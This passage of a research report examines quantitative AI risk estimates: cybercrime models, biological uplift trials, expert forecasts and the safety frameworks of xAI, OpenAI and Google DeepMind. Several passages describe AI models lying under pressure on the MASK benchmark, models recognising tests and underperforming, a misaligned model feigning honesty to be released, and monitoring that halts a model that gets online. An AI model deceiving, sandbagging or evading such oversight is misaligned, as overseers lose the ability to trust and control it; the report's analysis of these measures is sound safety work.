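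SaferAI's rule is to stop splitting a step once experts can estimate it, and to leave a step whole when data describe its outcome but not how it comes about. The team also defends decomposition for reasons other than accuracy. A critic of the $102 million estimate can object to the number of groups or the recovery cost, and someone with better data on either can replace that figure alone. With a direct estimate, two experts may differ by a factor of ten and not know why. Decomposition also helps defenders see which step AI makes easier. These benefits remain even if the total is no more accurate, but a developer that compares the total with a limit needs accuracy too. Researchers could test whether decomposition improves accuracy by randomly assigning experts to answer either the direct question or the split one, then comparing both sets of answers with the results of a trial.

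### When the steps are correlated

Another objection is that multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer if the steps depend on each other. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 30% of the time. The average chance at each step is 60%, and multiplying that across nine steps gives a 1% chance that an attack succeeds. But the skilled groups complete all nine steps 39% of the time and the others almost never do, so the true average is about 19%, nearly 20 times higher than the simple product.

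The multiplication is correct if each probability is conditional on success in the earlier steps. In the example, the groups that get through the first step are mostly skilled, so the right probability for the second step is 75%, and the probabilities for later steps rise towards 90%. Murray and colleagues and Anterola and colleagues both define their step probabilities this way, so the objection does not invalidate the formula. But experts may not make this adjustment when they give their estimates, because they would have to consider which attackers remain at every step. If they give the average for all attackers instead, the overall estimate will be too low.

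The present models have no such remedy for dependence between the larger factors. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably attempt them, but Murray and colleagues say they do not model this link. The published interval is also too narrow if the factors' true values tend to be high or low together, because the simulation draws each factor separately and separate draws seldom reach their extremes together. For late-2025 AI, multiplying all the low values in the ransomware scenario gives less than $1 million and multiplying all the high values gives about $13 billion, a wider range than the simulation produces.

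SaferAI reduces the problem in two ways. Each simulated total uses one expert's answers, which preserves that expert's general optimism or pessimism. All the estimates assume the same AI abilities, which accounts for some of the connection between steps. Neither accounts for criminals responding to one another's success.

### Attacks that nobody has imagined

A model of this kind assigns no probability to scenarios that its makers did not think of. Analysts can add a "leak" term, which reserves some probability for routes outside the model, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Even an attack that analysts do think of is hard to estimate if it has never happened. Its baseline is zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero, so the analyst has to invent an absolute number.

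People tend not to notice what a risk model leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, with several important branches removed, and asked how likely each remaining cause was. People should have moved the missing branches' probability to the category for all other problems, but they moved only a small part of it, and experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. Expert review of a finished risk model may therefore catch wrong numbers more reliably than missing scenarios.

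SaferAI argues in its defence that its estimates cover the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack probably make up a small share of the risk. This argument is reasonable for ordinary crime but weaker for catastrophes, because a rare event can dominate the average. For example, a new kind of attack with a 1% chance per year of causing $100 billion in damage would add $1 billion to the expected yearly cost, about ten times the ransomware baseline. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the total when a few extreme events cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

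*Dark Speculation* (2025), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, proposes a way to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes. One group would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including their causes and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, who price uncertain losses for a living, would then estimate how likely each story is and what it would cost. The two groups would work independently, so that the people who invent a story do not also decide how probable it is. Decision-makers would receive a summary of the results, and the process would repeat.

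The proposal addresses what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future disasters only from past ones. It would probably produce a wider range of scenarios than a selection based partly on past cases. But someone still has to imagine each event, and underwriters have no record of losses from AI catastrophes to use in pricing it. An insurer that charges too little loses money, which gives it a reason to be accurate. That reason may be absent here, because an underwriter who only gives an opinion doesn't risk such a loss. Even one who sold a policy would owe no more than its limit, and so would have little reason to distinguish a very large loss from an even larger one.

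### Use by developers

SaferAI hopes that developers will use its risk models when deciding whether to train or release an AI system. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and offer them as a starting point for criticism. They note that companies typically rely on capability thresholds without estimating the damage.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Google DeepMind researchers Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) broke cyberattacks into steps, drawing on more than 12,000 cases of attempted AI use in such attacks. According to Murray and colleagues, they looked for the steps that consume at least 10% of an attack's resources, then measured how far AI reduces the resources those steps require. This method can show a developer which abilities to test, but it doesn't estimate yearly damage, so it gives no figure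 to compare with a limit on harm.

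## Estimating biological risk from trials and expert forecasts

Estimates of cybercrime damage start from records of real attacks, but no comparable records exist for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues applied the risk equation to biological weapons but did not reach a number, because nobody has observed how often people attempt a sophisticated biological attack today, how often one succeeds or how many people it would kill. Analysts can correct a cybercrime estimate when better data arrive, but a biological estimate remains a structured guess by experts. The team also looked for, but did not find, a single test of AI models that covers the whole path to an attack, still separates strong models from weak ones and is widely accepted.

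Some researchers run uplift trials on tasks that resemble part of an attack, while others ask specialists directly how likely a catastrophe is. To turn a trial result into a probability of catastrophe, researchers must also make assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them the authorities would stop and how far a disease would spread.

### Anthropic's trial of written plans

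Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

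The control group averaged 25% and participants with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points either way. Participants with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Dividing by the control group's score gives an uplift factor of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

The factor is imprecise because the groups are so small. If the margins are plausible ranges for the averages, the factor for Opus 4 could be as low as 1.3 (50% ÷ 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% ÷ 12%). The high end is mostly due to uncertainty about how well people do without the model.

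Anthropic compared the result with two cut-offs. It judged that uplift of at least 5 times would create significant additional risk, and that uplift of at most 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable. It attributes both figures to "our threat analysis" but does not show how it derived them. It says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. The system card, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests, does not describe that model, so an outsider cannot tell what probability of catastrophe corresponds to an uplift of 2.8 times or why Anthropic considers it acceptable. Anthropic acknowledges that written plans are a much weaker proxy than real work, and describes its use of a similar cut-off for them as conservative.

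*AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* reports a criticism from the research institute Epoch AI that the upper cut-off would require a score of 125%, five times the control group's 25%. If 100% is the highest possible score, no model could have produced a factor above 4 in this trial. Anthropic's alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.

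Opus 4's result of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it close enough to the limit that it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold for significantly helping people with a basic technical background. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards, a step it called "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Its other tests had mixed results. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, and the model exceeded Anthropic's danger level on one of two long virology tasks. It outperformed experts on 17 of 33 knowledge questions, well below the 27 that would have caused concern.

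Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger safeguards. Its different treatment of Opus 4 is consistent with using the uplift figure to decide, but most of the other tests also ranked Opus 4 higher, so the trial may not have changed the decision. Anthropic clearly did not let the cut-off replace judgement, because applying it literally would have exempted Opus 4 from those safeguards.

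Anterola and colleagues report later results from what appears to be a separate series of Anthropic trials. In these trials, uplift rose from 1.82 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just under the company's preregistered limit of 2. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Newer models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then perform worse.

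### A randomised trial in the laboratory

A written plan cannot test the manual skill and rarely recorded knowledge that much laboratory work depends on. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants. The pilot found no sign of uplift, although all participants, including those with only internet access, did surprisingly well on its fairly basic tasks.

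*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, run over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and set them tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone, with no instruction in the laboratory methods. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

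Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models either cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

With only nine successes, the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect, so the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that language models help at all. For the core sequence, the estimated factor is 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). These estimates use more of the data than the registered comparison, but they deserve less weight because the researchers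 chose the method after seeing how few people finished.

Other results also suggest that language models gave some benefit. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of the language-model group than of the other group reached the step. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn such a lead into success. However, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants with language models found the models less useful as the weeks went by.

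The trial tested models from mid-2025, and more capable ones have been released since, so its interval is not an upper bound on the effect of current systems. The trial is still the best evidence that models can score well on written biology tests yet provide little or no measurable benefit in laboratory work.

### Carrying the interval into a risk estimate

A hypothetical example shows how much the width of these intervals matters. Suppose novices with only the internet have a 0.1% chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills one million people, which gives an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that language models multiply the novices' chance of success by the trial's ratio and change nothing else.

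| Estimate from the trial | Ratio: low / central / high | Expected deaths a year | Change from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered comparison, core sequence | 0.24 / 0.79 / 2.62 | 240 / 790 / 2,620 | −760 / −210 / +1,620 |
| Pooled analysis, core sequence | 0.69 / 1.32 / 2.35 | 690 / 1,320 / 2,350 | −310 / +320 / +1,350 |
| Pooled analysis, typical task | 0.74 / 1.42 / 2.62 | 740 / 1,420 / 2,620 | −260 / +420 / +1,620 |

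A regulator that accepted at most 500 additional expected deaths a year would approve the model based on any of the central estimates and reject it based on any of the high ones. The low estimates imply that the model saves lives. Unless the regulator also specifies which point in the interval to use, a company can choose one after seeing the result.

The baseline creates even more uncertainty. If it were ten times lower or higher, the 420 additional deaths in the last row would become 42 or 4,200. Uplift trials can't narrow that range because they don't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic. The example also keeps the number of attempts fixed.

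### From a trial result to an annual probability

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) replaces the invented baseline with an estimate. Righetti considers only individuals and very small groups who set out to cause an epidemic. His model starts with the size of the population and the share who could do the laboratory work. It then accounts for how many would get past the police and other obstacles, how many would try in a given year, how often a release would cause an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and how many people such an epidemic would kill. He draws the values from past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey.

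Righetti estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic without AI assistance is 0.15% (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%). He then supposes that a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can produce an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, and that AI also enables such graduates to write attack plans that national security judges rate as satisfactory. Without added safeguards, the annual probability would then rise to about 1.0% (range: 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

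The number of capable people grows elevenfold in this scenario, but the probability grows only sevenfold. Trained biologists account for most of the baseline risk in the model because Righetti considers them the most likely to try, and AI helps them less than it helps novices. Part of the increase comes from assuming that science graduates and the general public would be twice as willing to try, which no laboratory trial could test. Multiplying Righetti's central values gives an annual probability of about 1.1% with that assumption and about 0.7% without it.

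His figures for expected deaths are medians from a simulation, but comparing the estimate with a limit on expected deaths would require the mean. Multiplying the scenario's probability by his central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 26,000 deaths a year, nearly twice the 14,000 he reports. The mean is probably even higher, because the range for the probability has a long upper tail.

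Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found a rate 1.4 points lower with language models, whereas Righetti's scenario has a 10-point rise. A standard calculation from the trial's counts gives a range for the true difference of about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The trial is therefore evidence against a 10-point rise on those tasks with models from mid-2025. The comparison is only approximate, because Righetti's imagined trial would last longer and use an influenza strain.

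Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) gave their own values for the model. Their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. They had first read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, which helped them understand the questions but may also have moved their answers closer to his.

### Asking experts for the probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters directly estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI models reached certain abilities.

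The experts' median forecast was 0.3% at baseline, 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, and 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to produce an influenza virus.

The experts also forecast the risk in that last scenario with safeguards added. Developers would keep their models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions, and the law would require companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. With these safeguards, the median forecast fell to 0.4%, so the experts expected the package to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The 0.4% figure is close to an estimate of residual risk, but for society as a whole. A developer controls only part of the package and cannot tell from this figure how much its own safeguards would reduce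 the risk.

The forecasts are hard to reconcile because the experts gave a higher one for an AI that did well on a test than for an AI that enabled half of all non-experts to produce a virus, though the second would seem much nearer to causing an epidemic. They may have taken the test score as a sign of other abilities that the question did not mention. Either way, the 1.5% cannot be used as an estimate of the effect of a test score alone.

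### Forecasts of wider catastrophes

Several other forecasts cover AI catastrophes in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of language-model forecasts that takes the median of four leading models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. In September 2026, AIRO's median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, with individual models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. Experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered a similar question in May and June 2026 and gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

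A study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, published in June 2026, produced far higher figures. According to the trade publication IDM, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously in several rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between them. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks (a single category in the study), stayed above 10% even with cost-effective safeguards.

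| Forecast | What counts as the event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | An epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths that an individual or very small group causes | 0.15% a year, or 1.0% with the assumed AI abilities |
| Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study, experts | A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% in 2028, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a test |
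| MIT Delphi study | More than one million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | Above 10% by 2030 for 18 of 24 risks |
| LEAP experts | Much the same question as AIRO's | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| AIRO | An AI-caused event that kills at least 10% of the world's population | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 |

LEAP and the MIT study probably seem to conflict largely because they define catastrophe differently. LEAP's threshold is a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, while the MIT definition starts at one million deaths and can also be met by a financial loss without any deaths. At the $500 billion baseline for yearly cybercrime damage, an AI-driven rise of 5% that lasted four years would cost $100 billion. Whether that counts as a catastrophe in the MIT study depends on whether its experts added up losses over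 time or considered single events. The two panels also have different members, and without a common question nobody can tell how much of the gap is real disagreement.

These broad forecasts are of little help in deciding whether to release a particular model. They cover every developer and assume whatever safeguards the forecaster expects, so they don't estimate one model's marginal risk. AIRO is slightly more useful for this because it also estimates how the risk changes with AI capability. Each language model's forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 when it was conditioned on faster AI progress over the next six months than the model had predicted.

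### What can validate a forecast of a rare event

Waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs does little to show which risk estimate is right. Even a century without an epidemic would favour a risk of 0.3% a year over a risk of 1.5% a year by only about three to one.

Researchers can instead test forecasters on a related question whose answer will be known soon. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were known. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the language-model group completed them.

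| Forecasters | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial's results most accurately, followed by the 30 biosecurity experts and then the virologists, who know this kind of work best. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing a firm conclusion from one trial. But the choice of forecasters can affect a risk estimate considerably. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in an earlier tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk than biorisk experts did. If their greater accuracy in the laboratory trial carries over to such estimates, that is a reason to give their lower figures more weight.

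Accuracy on the trial may not carry over to forecasting the probability of an epidemic. Before the results, the median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median was 0.18%. Forecasters then learned that they had overestimated the language-model group's success about fivefold, but this had only a small effect on their estimates of the risk. Among the 65 who answered again, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 did not change their forecast. Perhaps they thought that novices account for little of the danger, or that newer models would soon do better.

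If a future trial found that 25% of people with language models succeeded, against 5% without them, the forecasters' median estimate of annual risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. That is an increase of 0.4 percentage points for a 20-point gain in the laboratory. Righetti's model adds about 0.9 points for a 10-point gain combined with help in planning, even though it covers only lone attackers and very small groups. Different interpreters can therefore draw quite different conclusions about risk from the same trial result.

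Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Correcting this error would raise an estimate of near-term risk, but experts also assumed too readily that such models would help novices in the laboratory, and correcting that would lower the estimate.

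Because AI gained that ability early, the conditional forecast can be checked against a later one. The median expert had put the risk for 2028 at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after AI had matched them, and the median forecast was 0.3%, even though their definition of an outbreak was broader and also included $1 trillion in damage. The participants were different, and some developers had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime. Still, a company that had adopted the conditional forecast as its risk estimate once AI matched the virologists would have reported a figure five times as high as the later panel's.

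Agreement between forecasters is weak support for an estimate unless they worked separately. Forecasts moved closer together in the second survey, but by then the participants had seen one another's predictions. The projects also overlap, so similar numbers from them are not independent confirmations. Righetti used data from the institute's biorisk study in his model, recruited superforecasters who had taken part in that study, and is a co-author of the laboratory trial.

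In support of AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that an AI model equalled superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Such a test can only score questions that have been settled, so good results are indirect evidence of how well a model can forecast a catastrophe in 2050. The models have also learned from human writing about AI risk, so their forecasts may partly repeat what experts have published.

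Willingness to attack is much harder to check than laboratory success. Righetti's estimate for trained biologists ranges from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year, a factor of 100.

### Whether safety frameworks use these figures

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six use some version of the same threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon. The forum lets each developer decide what "significantly" means and describes numerical risk thresholds as "difficult to implement reliably".

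The Frontier Model Forum quotes biological thresholds from 2025, and Anterola and colleagues quote later versions. None of these thresholds contains a probability or refers to any of the forecasts above, though companies may consult such forecasts internally. Anthropic's cut-offs of 2.8 and 5 come closest to a published link between a trial and a risk estimate, but Anthropic has not published the calculation behind them. It also acknowledges that its staff debate how large the biological risk is and whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it.

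Anthropic's 2026 policy, as Anterola and colleagues describe it, no longer specifies in advance which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a biological threshold. It instead calls for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, and the judgement on each model is made in its system card.

Righetti argues that his scenario would qualify as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework, which defines the term as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But any epidemic in his model would be large enough to meet that definition, however improbable it was. To use his estimate in a decision, OpenAI would also have to state what annual probability of such an epidemic it would accept.

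## Thresholds at xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A developer that does not state an acceptable probability of harm still needs a rule for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. In 2025, xAI used cut-offs on test scores. OpenAI describes dangerous abilities in words, and Google DeepMind refers to expected harm without giving a figure. These choices affect who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether outsiders can check that decision.

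### xAI's cut-offs

xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025) covers malicious use of its Grok models and loss of human control over them. For each risk, it sets one numerical condition that a model must meet before release. For malicious use, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry from an internal set that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. For loss of control, the model's dishonesty rate must be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark.

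MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tests whether a model will lie under pressure. Testers ask a question neutrally, then again in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, and they count it as a lie if the model contradicts its neutral answer. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Evasive answers count as neither lies nor honest answers. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14%, and evaded the question or gave no classifiable answer in the other 23%. A model could therefore meet xAI's condition while rarely giving honest answers.

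Neither cut-off is a quantified risk estimate. xAI said it most wanted to prevent attacks causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it did not explain how an answer rate of 1 in 20 relates to the chance of such an attack. It also did not say whether the restricted questions include attempts to get around the model's safeguards. If each rewording of a refused question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting one within 14 attempts.

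xAI also planned to test its models on virology, weapons-related knowledge, laboratory protocols and hacking, but attached no cut-offs to those tests. A draft from February 2025 had included some. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack ability, and the final version a month later no longer contained them, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, point out. The sequence looks bad for xAI, though it does not prove that Grok 4's scores were the reason for the change. For cyberattacks, xAI relied instead on outside tests that placed its models below a human professional.

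### Whether MASK measures the danger

Critics of the dishonesty cut-off argue that the score is almost no evidence about catastrophic misalignment. MASK measures whether a model will say something false when its instructions push it to, putting helpfulness before honesty. The catastrophic case is a model that pursues its own goals against its developer's wishes. Such a model might answer test questions honestly so that the developer would trust and release it, and a question about mammoths at a zoo is easy to recognise as a test. An honest model can also have harmful goals.

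Even if MASK measured the right thing, a model that lied 49% of the time would still pass under this cut-off. A developer could also lower the score by training the model on similar situations, which would make the score an even poorer guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

xAI's framework contains a partial answer. It presents deception as one of several tendencies that could make loss of control more likely, concedes that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and promises further thresholds. A defender could add that the models of 2025 lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, so a weak test of their intentions did little damage. The critics largely accept that the risk from those models was small. But this defence relies on evidence about abilities, and the MASK score contributes nothing to it.

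### How xAI applied and revised its cut-offs

The week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. In the model card, xAI reported a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9%. It nevertheless judged the overall risk low, because the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The MASK condition had no exception for weak or specialised models, although xAI did say in the framework that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark.

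xAI released the model even though its score did not meet the cut-off, so the cut-off did not decide the release. It did not replace expert judgement either, because xAI based the decision on its view of the model's abilities and likely users. The cut-off may still have influenced how xAI trained other models. xAI also published the unfavourable score, which it would have had reason to leave out if it cared only about appearances.

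xAI (2025) kept both cut-offs in the version of December 30, 2025, which it renamed the Frontier AI Framework, but replaced its own definition of a catastrophe with California's. The dishonesty limit stayed at 1 in 2, with no exception for programming models.

The version that took effect on June 30, 2026 (xAI, 2026) contains neither cut-off and no longer mentions MASK. xAI now promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each major risk, compare the result with risk tiers, and allow a safety margin. It does not publish the tiers. xAI then makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are.

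xAI does not explain the change. Dropping MASK removed a poor measure, and estimates of probability and severity would be more relevant to a release decision than a dishonesty score. But the revision also removed the only numerical conditions that an outsider could have caught xAI breaking. Anyone who read Grok Code Fast 1's model card in 2025 could compare 71.9% with 50%. Under the 2026 text, a reader with the same score could not tell whether xAI had followed its policy. None of the three versions names the person or committee that approves a release, though xAI assigns "risk owners" to manage particular risks.

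### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

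OpenAI's announcement of this version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. OpenAI gives a rough size for severe harm but, as Stelling and colleagues note, does not state what probability of that harm it would accept. An outsider therefore cannot calculate how effective the safeguards have to be. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the 2025 text explains more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, but calls it "underspecified", partly because it does not specify how much assurance safeguards must provide.

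One threshold that does contain a number is OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It is met if AI produces a full generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Because OpenAI can measure this speed-up only after months of very fast progress, it treats it as a late sign of Critical capability and pairs it with an earlier, non-numerical sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

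The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The evidence consists of automated tests and, where needed, more detailed studies, for example with outside specialists. In August 2026, before OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited internal evaluations and "expert assessments" to support the conclusion that the company could not rule out Critical capability. This standard is cautious because it requires evidence that a capability is absent, but OpenAI does not specify how much doubt is enough to prevent it from ruling a capability out.

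OpenAI's thresholds had a practical effect in this case, because the Critical designation brought stronger safeguards. Experts made the designation by judging the model's abilities, without a published risk estimate or a scoring rule to replace their judgement, so it matters a great deal who they are. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

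In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new document includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is outside the three areas above, and a procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

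On November 18, OpenAI published safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35-second limit is a measurable standard for a safeguard, but it sets no limit on risk. It is unclear whether these measures are part of the promised rewrite.

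### Google DeepMind's expected harm without a figure

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets them by identifying the foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities each would require. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

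The phrase suggests a calculation. If a model raised the chance of an event that would kill 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, the additional expected harm would be 100 deaths. "Severe scale" could refer to the 100,000 deaths or to the 100, and Google DeepMind attaches no number to either. Analysts who agreed on every probability could therefore still disagree about whether the model had reached the level.

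In practice, Google DeepMind relies on tests and internal review. Its "early warning evaluations" have an alert threshold meant to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Under the February 2025 version of the framework, a corporate governance body had to approve a safety case before general release of a model that had reached a critical level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The company has described its misalignment levels as exploratory and has set no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels.

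The latest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appears to be 3.1, dated April 17, 2026. An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes a new set of capability levels and a stronger security standard but finds the governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an assessment of that model under the framework. The assessment includes threat modelling, independent external tests, and checks on whether the model recognised it was being tested or deliberately underperformed.

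The alert threshold is the number most likely to affect decisions at Google DeepMind, because a test score above it should prompt a response. Nobody can show that expected harm affects decisions unless the company estimates it and names a value that would change the outcome. The phrase "expected harm" could help make decisions seem legitimate by making a judgement sound like a calculation, but there is no direct evidence that Google DeepMind chose it for that reason. It may just describe what the company's experts try to judge.

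### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores. The best possible combination takes the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion.

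| | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI (August 2025 version) | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of twelve companies | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best possible combination | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

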